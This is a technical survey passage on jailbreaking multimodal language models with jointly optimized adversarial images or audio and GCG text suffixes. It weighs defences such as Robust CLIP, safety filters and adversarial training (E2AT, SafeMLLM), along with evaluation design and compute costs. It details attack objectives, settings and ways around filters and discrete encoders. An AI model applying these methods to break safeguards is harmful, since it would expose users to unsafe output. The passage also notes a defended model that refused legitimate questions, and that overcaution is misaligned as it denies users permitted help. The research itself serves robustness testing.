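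There is some indirect evidence that coordination matters for images. Fang and colleagues found that their image-text attack worked less well without joint optimization. But the attack aims to make a model produce a fixed phrase, such as "I am sorry", rather than comply with a harmful request. It also doesn't search over tokens, so we can learn little from it about attacks that do.

Other results depend more on how models process sound. Music was the best starting clip, and longer clips generally worked better. Spoken words in a clip could distract the model from the typed request. Audio's weakness relative to text may not carry over to images either, since the image-only attack in the UMK experiments clearly beat GCG with the same kind of target. But that attack could change the image without limit, while JAMA could barely change its clips.

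Adversarial audio can also act partly as a second text input. When Gupta and colleagues let the audio change freely, SALMONN's speech recognizer transcribed the noise as hostile speech, often in the first person. Perturbations too quiet to hear left the transcription unchanged but still succeeded 7% to 40% of the time. JAMA limits its perturbations to 0.001, which is within the range Gupta and colleagues found inaudible, so it probably doesn't work mainly through hidden speech.

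The results also may not hold for speech models in general, because Krishnan and colleagues chose models suited to the attack. *AdvWave* (2024) explains that some audio models convert sound into discrete tokens, which stops gradients from reaching the waveform. Its attack first optimizes the tokens and then looks for a sound that produces them. Krishnan and colleagues avoided models with this obstacle and rewrote parts of the audio processing so that gradients could pass through.

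The evidence also suggests that the audio half of the attack transfers poorly between models. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies audio attacks on models that also take video, reports that attacks optimized on VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 10.3% of the time on that model, 4.6% on Qwen2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen3 Omni. Chen and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2 Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Krishnan and colleagues tested JAMA only on the models they optimized it on, so their work doesn't show whether adding a suffix would improve transfer.

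Qwen2.5 Omni and Gemma 3N also accept images. Repeating the experiment on them with an image instead of the audio clip would show which results come from the audio and which come from the language model.

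## Models with a hardened image encoder, a filter or adversarial training

Most of the models discussed so far had no protection beyond their safety training. A developer can also defend one of the inputs, for instance by retraining the image encoder to resist small pixel changes or by screening images with a filter. An attacker who controls both inputs may then rely more on the undefended one. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models with a Multimodal Attack*, a 2025 project, tested its combination of PGD and GCG on one model with each kind of defence.

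### A hardened encoder protects only the image

The first model was LLaVA with a hardened version of CLIP. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder so that small changes to a picture have less effect on the encoder's output. For each training image $x_i$, PGD looks for the altered image $z$ whose representation is furthest from the one the original encoder gave $x_i$. Training then reduces that distance:

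$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert z - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

$\phi_0$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the new one, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The unaltered image is one of the allowed choices of $z$, so the loss also keeps the two encoders' outputs similar on ordinary images. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Retraining the encoder took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

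Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with VAJM images and Qi and colleagues' 40 harmful instructions. They optimized the images separately for each encoder, so the attack had full access to the defended model. They had trained the robust encoder with $\varepsilon = 4/255$.

| Largest pixel change in the attack | Harmful replies, original CLIP | Harmful replies, Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
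| No attack | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The robust encoder almost neutralized image changes up to eight times larger than those it was trained on. At 64/255 the attack began to work again, though mostly for instructions that attack a social group. An image with no limit on its pixels, like the ones in UMK and the alternating pair, might well work even better. Schlarmann and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

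The protection also reduced LLaVA's accuracy, from 74.5% to 68.3% on a standard test of questions about pictures and from 37.1% to 27.6% on questions about text in pictures. Accuracy fell less with an encoder trained with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, to 71.7% and 31.9%, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not include that encoder in the jailbreak test.

Typed text never passes through the image encoder, so a GCG suffix targets the same language model whether or not the encoder is hardened. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that the language side needs its own defence. As one would expect, the PGD-plus-GCG project found that PGD alone performed poorly against LLaVA with Robust CLIP, while the image-suffix pair reached a lower average loss than any other attack tested.

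The defence on this model targets the image-only attack, so beating that attack shows little. The comparison with GCG is more useful because GCG attacks the text, which is undefended. The project page ranks the attacks by loss on this model but does not give the size of the gap, the number of requests or any success rates, so it is unclear how much the weakened image added to the suffix.

### An image filter that doesn't read the prompt

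The project's second target combined Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2025, with a safety filter. The image-only attack never succeeded against it. The jointly optimized image and suffix did, with a final loss a little over half that of GCG alone. The project page describes the pair's success rate as high but gives no figure for it or for GCG, so the suffix alone may have jailbroken nearly as many requests.

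The page gives the filter's name as "GemmaShield2", which probably means ShieldGemma 2. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a separate 4-billion-parameter model that takes an image and a written policy and estimates the probability that the image violates the policy. The standard policies cover sexually explicit content, violence and dangerous content. The model classifies one image at a time, and Google did not design it for conversations that mix images and text. Its predecessor, which Google presented in *ShieldGemma* (2024), screens text in both the user's input and the model's replies.

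If the filter was ShieldGemma 2, it would not have checked the suffix or the harmful reply. It probably would not have blocked the image either, since a slightly altered photograph of a harmless scene still shows a harmless scene. The image-only attack may therefore have failed only because Gemma itself resists small pixel changes. Repeating the attacks on Gemma without the filter would show whether the filter contributed.

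It is also unclear from the project page whether the filter was part of the system during the search. The affirmative-target loss depends only on Gemma's output probabilities, so a separate classifier affects it only if the attacker adds a term for the classifier's verdict. If the researchers applied the filter only to finished pairs, the pairs got past a defence they had not been optimized to evade. If they never ran it on the finished images, the experiment did not test the filter. In either case, the result shows that defending the image is not enough when the suffix can still be effective, but it is weak evidence that coordinating the two inputs defeats a filter.

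### Why half the loss may not mean more jailbreaks

For a single request, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the compliant opening. Halving the loss replaces $p$ with its square root:

$$-\log p' = \tfrac{1}{2}(-\log p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p' = \sqrt{p}$$

The practical effect depends on the starting probability. If it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the attack still nearly always fails. A rise from 25% to 50% is a large gain, while an attack that goes from 81% to 90% already worked most of the time. An average over several requests hides these differences because it can fall sharply when the search makes a few easy requests easier.

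The loss also doesn't account for the probability of other responses. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that an attack can make the compliant opening more probable while leaving a refusal probable enough for the model to produce it. Their attack therefore also rewards making compliance more probable than refusal. They didn't simply minimize the probability of a refusal, because that can make the model produce nonsense.

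A model can start its answer compliantly and still give a useless one, as happened with several of the image-only attacks above. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* reports that the image with the lowest loss is not always the most effective. Similarly, in the speech experiments, SAMA's pairs reached roughly the same final loss as JAMA's but succeeded less often on average.

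The pair's lower loss is also partly to be expected, because a search over both the image and the suffix can in principle reach any loss that a suffix search can reach with the same starting image, and usually a lower one. The Gemma result shows that PGD could still lower the loss when combined with a suffix, even though PGD alone never produced a jailbreak. To show that the joint search also produced more jailbreaks, the researchers would need to report how many requests each attack succeeded on.

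### Adversarial training on both inputs

A developer who wants to protect the image and the text can use adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. A 2025 defence, first named ProEAT and later E2AT, applies this to both inputs:

1. PGD changes an ImageNet photograph by at most 8/255 per colour value.
2. GCG runs for 20 steps to find a suffix for one of the 520 AdvBench requests.
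3. The model receives the altered photograph, the request and the suffix, and training makes a refusal more probable.

The training updates the projection layer and the language model but leaves the image encoder alone. A second loss, on ordinary questions and answers, is meant to keep the model useful. The program tracks a moving average $M$ of each loss and sets the weights accordingly:

$$w_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{adv}} + M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad w_{\text{normal}} = \frac{M_{\text{normal}}}{M_{\text{adv}} + M_{\text{normal}}}$$

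The larger loss gets more weight, so training concentrates on the task the model currently does worse. An additional term limits how far the model's behaviour drifts from that of a reference copy.

The developers' "joint optimization" trains the model's response to both inputs together, but in effect the image and the suffix are made separately. The published objective for the suffix search does not include the image, so the suffix never adapts to the altered photograph. In the JailBound experiments, attacks made separately in this way were weaker than jointly optimized pairs.

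The main test used JailBreakV-28K, a collection of 28,000 ready-made jailbreaks. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of harmless questions about pictures.

| Measure | No defence | Robust CLIP | VLGuard | E2AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: logical tricks, ASR | 64% | 68% | 5% | 0% |
| Text: persuasion, ASR | 25% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Text: jailbreak templates, ASR | 69% | 64% | 50% | 8% |
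| FigStep, ASR | 36% | 34% | 0% | 18% |
| Related picture, ASR | 32% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average ASR | 45.2% | 43.8% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy on harmless questions | 54.5% | 50.8% | Not reported | 57.7% |

VLGuard is ordinary safety training on harmful pictures and questions paired with safe answers. It did better than E2AT on FigStep but much worse on jailbreak templates, which are ready-made prompts with a slot for the request.

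This test isn't suited to Robust CLIP, which appears almost useless in it. Three of the five attacks rely on wording, and the other two put readable text or a recognizable subject in the picture. None depends on small optimized pixel changes, the only thing Robust CLIP defends against. The E2AT paper also concludes that training the projection layer works better than hardening the encoder, again from tests with FigStep and related pictures. Testing both defended models against an image-only PGD attack would be a fairer comparison.

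### How solid the E2AT results are

E2AT raised LLaVA's accuracy by about 3 points and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on mPLUG-Owl2 and 0.7 on Bunny, a model with 4 billion parameters. But Bunny's accuracy and attack success figures seem to come from different stages of training. The 54.7% accuracy matches the model after one pass through the training data, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. The near-zero attack success rates match the model after two or three passes, when accuracy had fallen to 52.7% and then 51.3%. The stronger protection therefore probably lowers Bunny's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

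The LLaVA results also vary across experiments, and the developers do not explain why. Three of their tables include a model trained with PGD and GCG that scores exactly 57.7% on harmless questions, which suggests that it is the same model. FigStep's success rate against it is 18%, 7% and 4% in the three tables, and the related-picture rate is 0%, 27% and 16%. The tests may have used different samples of attacks. Differences this large make it risky to rank defences by small gaps.

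An ablation on Bunny raises a question about why the training works. Without a defence, the model had an average ASR of 26.6%. Training on altered images alone reduced this to 7%, while training on GCG suffixes alone left it at 27% and increased the success of two of the three text attacks. This is odd if the model learns to resist each kind of attack by training on it. Some of the benefit may come from training the model to refuse 520 harmful requests, whether or not an attack is attached. The developers did not test training on the requests without attacks, which would have shown how much the altered images and suffixes add.

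### Attacks made before the defence

The main E2AT test used only attacks that existed before the defended model. This shows whether the defence stops known attacks, but an attacker with the new weights can optimize new ones against it. These can be much more effective, as Schlarmann and colleagues found with Robust CLIP. They measured the quality of LLaVA's picture captions with the robust encoder. The score was 102.4 on unaltered pictures and 105.3 on a smaller sample altered to fool LLaVA with the original encoder, so the old attack had no visible effect. The score fell to 40.9 when they optimized the alterations on the robust model itself.

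Yin and colleagues found a similar difference between attacks when they tested VLGuard and their own defence, SafeMLLM. The table gives averages for LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B.

| Attack | Optimized on the defended model | No defence | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues' image | Yes | 67.0% | 62.0% | 3.0% |
| VAJM image | Yes | 48.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffix | Yes | 63.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
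| AutoDAN text | Yes | 82.5% | 71.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep | No | 43.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Related picture | No | 25.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

VLGuard nearly eliminated the two fixed attacks but had little effect on three of the four optimized ones. On LLaVA-7B, GCG's success rate even rose from 62% to 79% after the safety training. Testing VLGuard only with FigStep and related pictures would have made LLaVA seem almost immune.

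The E2AT paper includes a separate test with an attacker who knows about the defence. On LLaVA, BAP's success rate fell from 68% to 2%, GCG's from 98% to 8% and AutoDAN's from 100% to 8%, with 100 attempts for each. These reductions are large even allowing for the small number of attempts. BAP's true success rate against the defence could, just about plausibly, be as high as 7%, which is still far below 68%.

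But the description of this test lists only standard attacks, with no changes to get around the defence. It also leaves out how many steps each search ran and whether BAP's image came from a new search on the trained model. Researchers usually test GCG on AdvBench, and E2AT trains on all 520 AdvBench requests. If this test used them too, the model had already learned to refuse them.

BAP is the only attack in this group that optimizes both the image and the prompt, but it never adapts the image to the prompt's wording, and most of its success on MiniGPT-4 came from the rewritten prompts. It may therefore have failed against E2AT mainly because the model learned to recognize disguised requests. That test doesn't show how the model would handle an image and a suffix that PGD and GCG optimize together.

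### SafeMLLM trains on a joint attack but isn't tested on one

SafeMLLM comes closer to joint optimization during training. Yin and colleagues place one block of adversarial vectors before the request, where the image would normally go, and another after it, where a suffix would go. Gradient descent updates both blocks to minimize the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(P^{h}, P^{t}) = -\sum_{n} \Big[\log p(c_n) + \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(c_n) - \log p(r_n)\big)\Big]$$

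The probabilities are those of a compliant opening $c_n$ and a refusal $r_n$, given request $n$ between the blocks $P^{h}$ and $P^{t}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ weights the second term, which rewards the attack for making compliance more probable than refusal. Training then holds both blocks fixed and updates the model to favor refusal over compliance, while another loss preserves its answers to harmless questions.

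Because the vectors don't have to correspond to a real image or real tokens, the training attack doesn't have to search through token swaps or run the image encoder repeatedly. It also has more freedom than a user would have, so a model that withstands it might also withstand a real image and suffix. But the training finds these vectors with a limited number of gradient steps and covers only the attacks that those steps reach.

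Across the study's six models, all versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, SafeMLLM reduced the ASR of Niu and colleagues' image attack from 64.0% to 1.5% and that of GCG from 59.0% to zero. An ablation on the larger models suggests that both blocks help, though not equally. Without the block in the image position, the image attack succeeded on 5% of requests with MiniGPT-4, 23% with InstructBLIP and 1% with LLaVA. Without the block in the suffix position, the rates were 2%, 1% and 0%. The image block is expected to matter more against an image attack, and Yin and colleagues report no matching ablation with a text attack.

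Yin and colleagues describe combining an optimized image with an optimized suffix as the straightforward way to look for the worst case, and they warn that attacking only one input may be too weak a test for a vision-language model. However, none of the six attacks they used to test SafeMLLM optimizes both. FigStep and the related pictures use an image and text together, but without a gradient search. Among these defenses, SafeMLLM has the best published results against attacks on one input at a time, but its resistance to a jointly optimized pair is untested.

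### Newer defences

No one appears to have published a later test of E2AT or SafeMLLM with a jointly optimized image and suffix. Several defences from 2026 also focus on the image. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts the continuous image representation into a limited set of discrete codes, which blocks the usual gradient path to the pixels. The audio attack AdvWave got past a similar obstacle by optimizing the discrete tokens first. A convincing test of a discrete image encoder would combine an attack of that kind with a suffix.

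*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* describes a defence that adjusts how much weight the model gives to each part of the image while it is answering. This could weaken the image half of an adversarial image-text pair. An attacker who ran the search with the defence switched on might rely more on the text suffix, much as the PGD-plus-GCG project seems to have done with Robust CLIP.

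The term "joint" can be misleading in this literature. In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu defend against "joint-modal" attacks, in which a harmless-looking picture and a harmless-looking text express a harmful request only in combination. Shayegani and colleagues' pairs work this way. A filter for such pairs has to understand what the two inputs mean together, and success at that task is weak evidence that it would stop an optimized image with a gibberish suffix.

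### Tests that a robustness claim needs

An evaluator has to run each search on the complete defended system, including any safety prompt or filter, before claiming that a model resists attacks on both image and text. The test of JPS against AdaShield, for instance, did not repeat the search with the safety prompt in place. If a filter can block an input or a reply, the attacker should be able to optimize against its decisions too, and a jailbreak should count only if it gets past the filter.

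| Test on the defended system | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain requests with an ordinary image | How often the model complies without an attack |
| Optimized image, ordinary text | Whether the image side is still open |
| Optimized text, ordinary image | Whether the text side is still open |
| Image and text optimized separately, then combined | Whether a second adversarial input is enough to break the defence |
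| One input optimized first, then the other, in both orders | Whether adapting one input to the other breaks it |
| Image and text optimized together | Whether the defence fails only when both can adapt |

The joint attack can't replace the others, because a joint search can miss attacks that a simpler one would find, as JAMA sometimes did. One remedy is to start some joint runs from the best single-input results. The evaluator should also report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. If two attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, together they may succeed on 10% to 20%, depending on how much those requests overlap.

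When a success rate is very low, the attack needs checking as well as the defence. Schlarmann and colleagues found that one of their image attacks on LLaVA was much less successful with 500 steps than with 10,000. In their jailbreak test, success rose again once the attack could change the pixels enough. If an image attack still never works when the pixels can take any value, the search may be failing for technical reasons, such as gradients that don't reach the image. This check would make the Gemma experiment more informative.

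Varying the attack objective also helps. E2AT and SafeMLLM both train the model to refuse when an attack pushes it toward an affirmative opening, so a test that uses only that target closely resembles the training. Alternatives include the VAJM objective and JailBound's, which targets internal activations.

Finally, a model can become robust by refusing nearly everything. In E2AT's experiments, LLaVA trained with one fixed refusal sentence began giving that sentence in response to legitimate questions, and its accuracy fell to 50.5%. Without SafeMLLM's loss for harmless questions, the usefulness of the larger MiniGPT-4's answers fell from 6.8 to 2.1 on a ten-point scale. The harmless test questions should include some with noisy images or odd strings of text, because a model that refuses whenever either appears would resist every attack in the table.

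## What joint optimization costs to compute

The searches in that table need widely different amounts of compute, mainly because GCG has to test so many candidate suffixes. A joint attack usually has to test each suffix together with the image.

### The cost of one step

Let $F$ be the computation for one forward pass over an image, a request, a suffix and a target. With the model's weights frozen, a backward pass takes about as much again, because the program needs gradients for the inputs but not for the weights. An image update on a batch of $b$ requests therefore costs about $2bF$. A joint step can use the same gradients for the suffix, but it also has to test $C$ candidates on every request in the batch:

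$$\text{image step} \approx 2bF, \qquad \text{joint step} \approx 2bF + CbF$$

A joint step takes $1 + C/2$ times as much compute as an image step, where $C$ is the number of candidates. That is about 126 times as much with 250 candidates and about 17 times as much with 32. A text-only GCG step needs the same number of passes as a joint step, so the two differ only in compute per pass.

### Image length and reused work

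The compute needed for a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to sequence length. Suppose the request, suffix and target have 20 tokens each. MiniGPT-4's image adds 32 positions to these 60, so including it means each candidate test takes about 1.5 times as much compute. LLaVA-1.5's image adds 576 positions, so each test takes more than ten times as much.

Much of this work is avoidable. In most of these models, the computation at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it. If the image and request come before the suffix, their computation is the same for every candidate, so a program can do it once, store the result and process only the suffix and target in each test.

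| Model | Positions per test, text only | With the image | With the image and request stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 60 | 92 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60 | 636 | 40 |

The table leaves out the compute for attending to the stored positions, which is small for sequences this short. Storing these positions takes about 0.3 gigabytes of memory per request for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 16-bit precision. Making a separate copy for each of 128 candidates would take 40 gigabytes.

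Reuse doesn't work if the suffix comes before the image. It also doesn't work for the image part of InstructBLIP, because Wang, Ji and colleagues explain that this part extracts image features to suit the instruction. The suffix is part of the instruction, so the program has to compute the image features again for every candidate suffix.

An attack that updates both inputs in one loop must rebuild the stored part whenever the image changes. The alternating attack keeps its image fixed for 20 suffix steps, so it could build the stored part once for all 20. This would save fairly little computation, because rebuilding requires processing 596 positions per request on LLaVA-1.5, while testing 128 candidates requires processing 5,120.

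### UMK's 400,000 candidate tests

UMK updates its suffix only at every tenth joint step, so its 2,000 joint steps include 200 suffix updates. This interval is its "image-text attack ratio" of 10. The algorithm in the first version of the paper updates the suffix only when the step number is divisible by that ratio.

| Part of the search | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, image-only stage | 5,000 steps × 8 sentences | 40,000 |
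| Gradients, joint stage | 2,000 steps × 8 requests | 16,000 |
| Candidate tests | 200 updates × 250 candidates × 8 requests | 400,000 |

If each gradient counts as two forward passes, the attack takes the equivalent of 512,000 forward passes. Candidate tests make up 78% of that total, although only 200 of the 7,000 steps change the suffix. Updating the suffix at every step would take 4 million candidate tests and about eight times as much compute overall.

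UMK nevertheless tries only 50,000 suffixes in total, compared with 256,000 in a standard 500-step GCG run. The suffix updates were still lowering the loss late in UMK's run, so a longer text search might have found a better suffix.

The same number of tests could also cover 25 candidates at every step. The search would then update the suffix each time the image changes, but it would choose each swap from a smaller set. The ablations by Wang, Ji and colleagues don't vary the ratio, so it is unclear which works better.

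### Published settings

The table lists gradient steps, candidate tests and language-model calls separately because they can't be added together. A candidate test processes a known sequence in one pass, while generating a 300-token reply takes about 300 short passes in a row, one for each token. Calls to ChatGPT run on another company's hardware, so the attacker spends money on them rather than computing time.

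| Attack | Image or audio steps | Suffix updates × candidates | Language-model calls during the search | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMK | 7,000 | 200 × 250 | None | One A100 |
| Alternating pair | 2,500 | 1,000 × 128 | None | Four A40s |
| GCG baseline for the alternating pair | None | 500 × 512 | None | Four A40s |
| BAP | 3,000 | None | Up to 17 per request | A800 cluster of unstated size |
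| JPS | About 120 | None | 15 per training request, plus 20 | Not stated |
| JAMA | 1,000 | 1,000 × 32 | None | One H100 for the timing test |

BAP makes at most 17 calls for a request, when all five rewrites are needed: six replies from the target, six verdicts from the judge and the five rewrites. Each of JPS's five rounds takes three calls per training request (one reply and two scores), plus four calls per round for two summaries and two revisions. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of training requests, but with 50 of them the search would take 770 calls.

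The experimental descriptions of UMK, the alternating attack and BAP give the hardware but not how long the searches took, and the description of JPS gives neither. Krishnan and colleagues measured running time, but only to compare JAMA with SAMA.

The settings of the alternating attack are also ambiguous. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe 50 rounds, each with 50 image steps and 20 suffix steps, but the symbols they attach to these numbers don't match their algorithm. If the symbols were right, each round would have 50 suffix steps, and each gradient average would use 20 noisy copies of the input. But the paper's next sentence gives the number of copies as 5, so the written description is probably right.

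They also give a "batch size" of 128 for finding the best replacements "for image perturbation". This is almost certainly the number of candidate suffixes, because an image update has no replacements to choose from and the training set has only 25 requests.

The paper does not report how many requests are in each random batch, so the attack's total compute is uncertain by a factor of about three. The attack would run about 1 million candidate tests with eight requests per batch, and 3.2 million with all 25.

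Averaging gradients requires six gradients per step instead of one, or 21,000 per request over the whole attack instead of 3,500. Most of the compute goes to testing candidates, so this increases the total by only about a quarter. The averaging accompanied gains of three to six points on other models, which is a good return for fairly little extra compute if those gains are real.

JPS needs only about 20 image steps per stage, while earlier attacks use thousands. Chen and colleagues credit the fixed instruction about the opening for the difference, but it had a smaller effect in their own test, where the search levelled off at about epoch 11 with the instruction and epoch 16 without it.

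Part of the difference may come from the stopping rule. JPS stops once the loss for every training request falls below 0.01, while VAJM and UMK run for a fixed number of steps, even if fewer would be enough. Each JPS step covers the whole training set, so it can take more compute than a UMK step, which covers eight requests.

### Narrowing the search as it proceeds

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models with a Multimodal Attack* describes a way to run PGD and GCG together with less compute. The search tests many candidate suffixes per step at first, to find a promising direction quickly, and fewer as it converges. The recommended schedule for practical use goes from 256 candidates to 128.

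If the width falls steadily from 256 to 128, it averages 192. That means 25% fewer tests than a constant 256, or half the saving from using 128 throughout. According to the project page, scheduling recovers most of the speed of a narrow search while keeping nearly all the strength of a wide one. A steady decline can't recover that much speed, so the width would have to drop early. The page includes no running times or success rates to check the trade-off.

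Narrowing the search late has a drawback, because swaps that lower the loss probably become rarer as the suffix improves. Suppose that 10% of candidates lower the loss early in the search, but only 0.5% do later. A sample of 128 candidates will almost certainly include an improvement early on, but later it will include one only 47% of the time, compared with 72% for a sample of 256.

But late improvements also tend to be small, so missing one may not matter much, and PGD can keep lowering the loss in the meantime. The loss curves from the speech experiments support this view, but UMK's late suffix updates are evidence against it.

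A good test would compare three searches with the same total number of candidates: one that narrows from 256 to 128, one that widens from 128 to 256, and one that stays at 192. If the constant search did as well as the narrowing one, the benefit would come from the average width, not the schedule.

### One-time and repeated costs

A universal pair takes a lot of compute to make but almost none to reuse. If the search takes $U$ units of compute, the average over $N$ requests is $U/N$ per request, plus the compute for one reply from the target. An attack that optimizes a new input for each request must run a full search every time.

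With the standard GCG settings, optimizing a separate suffix for each request takes 256,000 candidate tests per request, or 25.6 million for 100 requests. A universal suffix tested on 25 training requests takes at most 6.4 million and then works with any number of new requests, so the universal search takes fewer tests for anyone with more than 25 requests.

The extra cost of separate searches would be worthwhile if they succeeded more often. Wang, Hu and colleagues found little sign of this, as judged by GPT-4:

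| Model | Attack | Optimized for each request | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | GCG | 50% | 75% |
| LLaVA-7B | VAJM | 70% | 46% |
| LLaVA-7B | Alternating pair | 80% | 80% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | GCG | 65% | 77% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | VAJM | 51% | 66% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | Alternating pair | 75% | 85% |

The universal version did at least as well in five of the six cases. The two columns use different samples of AdvBench requests, so small differences mean little, but separate searches did not consistently improve results.

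BAP requires both one-time and per-request computation, because it reuses one image across requests but searches for a new text prompt for each. For 1,000 requests, the text searches take up to 6,000 replies from the target and 11,000 calls to ChatGPT, though searches that succeed early need fewer. Ying and colleagues list the computation for the text search as a limitation of their method.

JailBound and the black-box attacks have no universal part to reuse. The compute they need varies greatly, from at most 40 queries per request for VERA-V to perhaps tens of thousands for PBI-Attack.

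A universal pair needs to be computed only once for each model. UMK transfers poorly, so an attacker with five target models would have to run the search five times. Developers who use such attacks for testing also have to repeat the search whenever they retrain a model. A pair that transfers well avoids these repeated searches, even if finding it takes more compute.

### Comparisons at equal computation

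None of the main comparisons between joint and single-input attacks gives both kinds the same amount of computation. The estimates below count a gradient as two forward passes and assume the same number of requests per step, sequences of equal length and no reuse of stored computations. The last row is instead inferred from measured running times.

| Joint attack | Single-input attack | Computation of the joint attack, relative to the single-input attack |
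|---|---|---|
| UMK | Image with both objectives | 4.6 times |
| UMK | VAJM image | 6.4 times |
| Alternating pair | VAJM image | 17 times |
| Alternating pair | GCG suffix | 0.7 times |
| JAMA | Audio only | 17 times |
| JAMA | Text only | More than 4 times |

The first row covers the ablation in which the suffix raised UMK's success rate from 89% to 96%. If the image-only version ran for the same 7,000 steps, it used less than a quarter of UMK's computation. With equal computation, it could have run for another 25,000 steps. But more steps might not have closed the gap. When Cheng and colleagues doubled UMK's running time from 10 to 20 hours, its success rate rose by only about 2 points.

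The alternating attack is the only joint attack in the table that may have used less computation than its text-only baseline, since GCG tested twice as many candidates. But this depends on whether the GCG search included an image. If it didn't, each GCG test on LLaVA would be much shorter, and the image-text pair would have taken about seven times as much computation as the GCG suffix. The pair's lead over the VAJM image is harder to interpret, because the VAJM search used far less computation under either assumption.

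Krishnan and colleagues gave JAMA and its single-input baselines 1,000 steps each, but this did not equalize their computation. The text-only attack is the same as SAMA's first stage, so it must take less time than SAMA, which takes at most a quarter of JAMA's time. In the time JAMA needs, the text-only attack could test about 128 candidates per step instead of 32. A wider search would probably help more than extra steps, because the text-only loss had already levelled off.

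The audio-only attack could run for about 17,000 steps with the same amount of computation as JAMA. Its loss was still falling when the search ended, so a longer run would probably have helped it the most.

More computation doesn't explain every difference between attacks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, JPS succeeded about twice as often as UMK on InternVL2, with roughly 120 image steps against UMK's full 7,000, so its lead did not come from a longer gradient search. The total computation isn't directly comparable, because JPS also used hundreds of language-model calls if its training set was of ordinary size.
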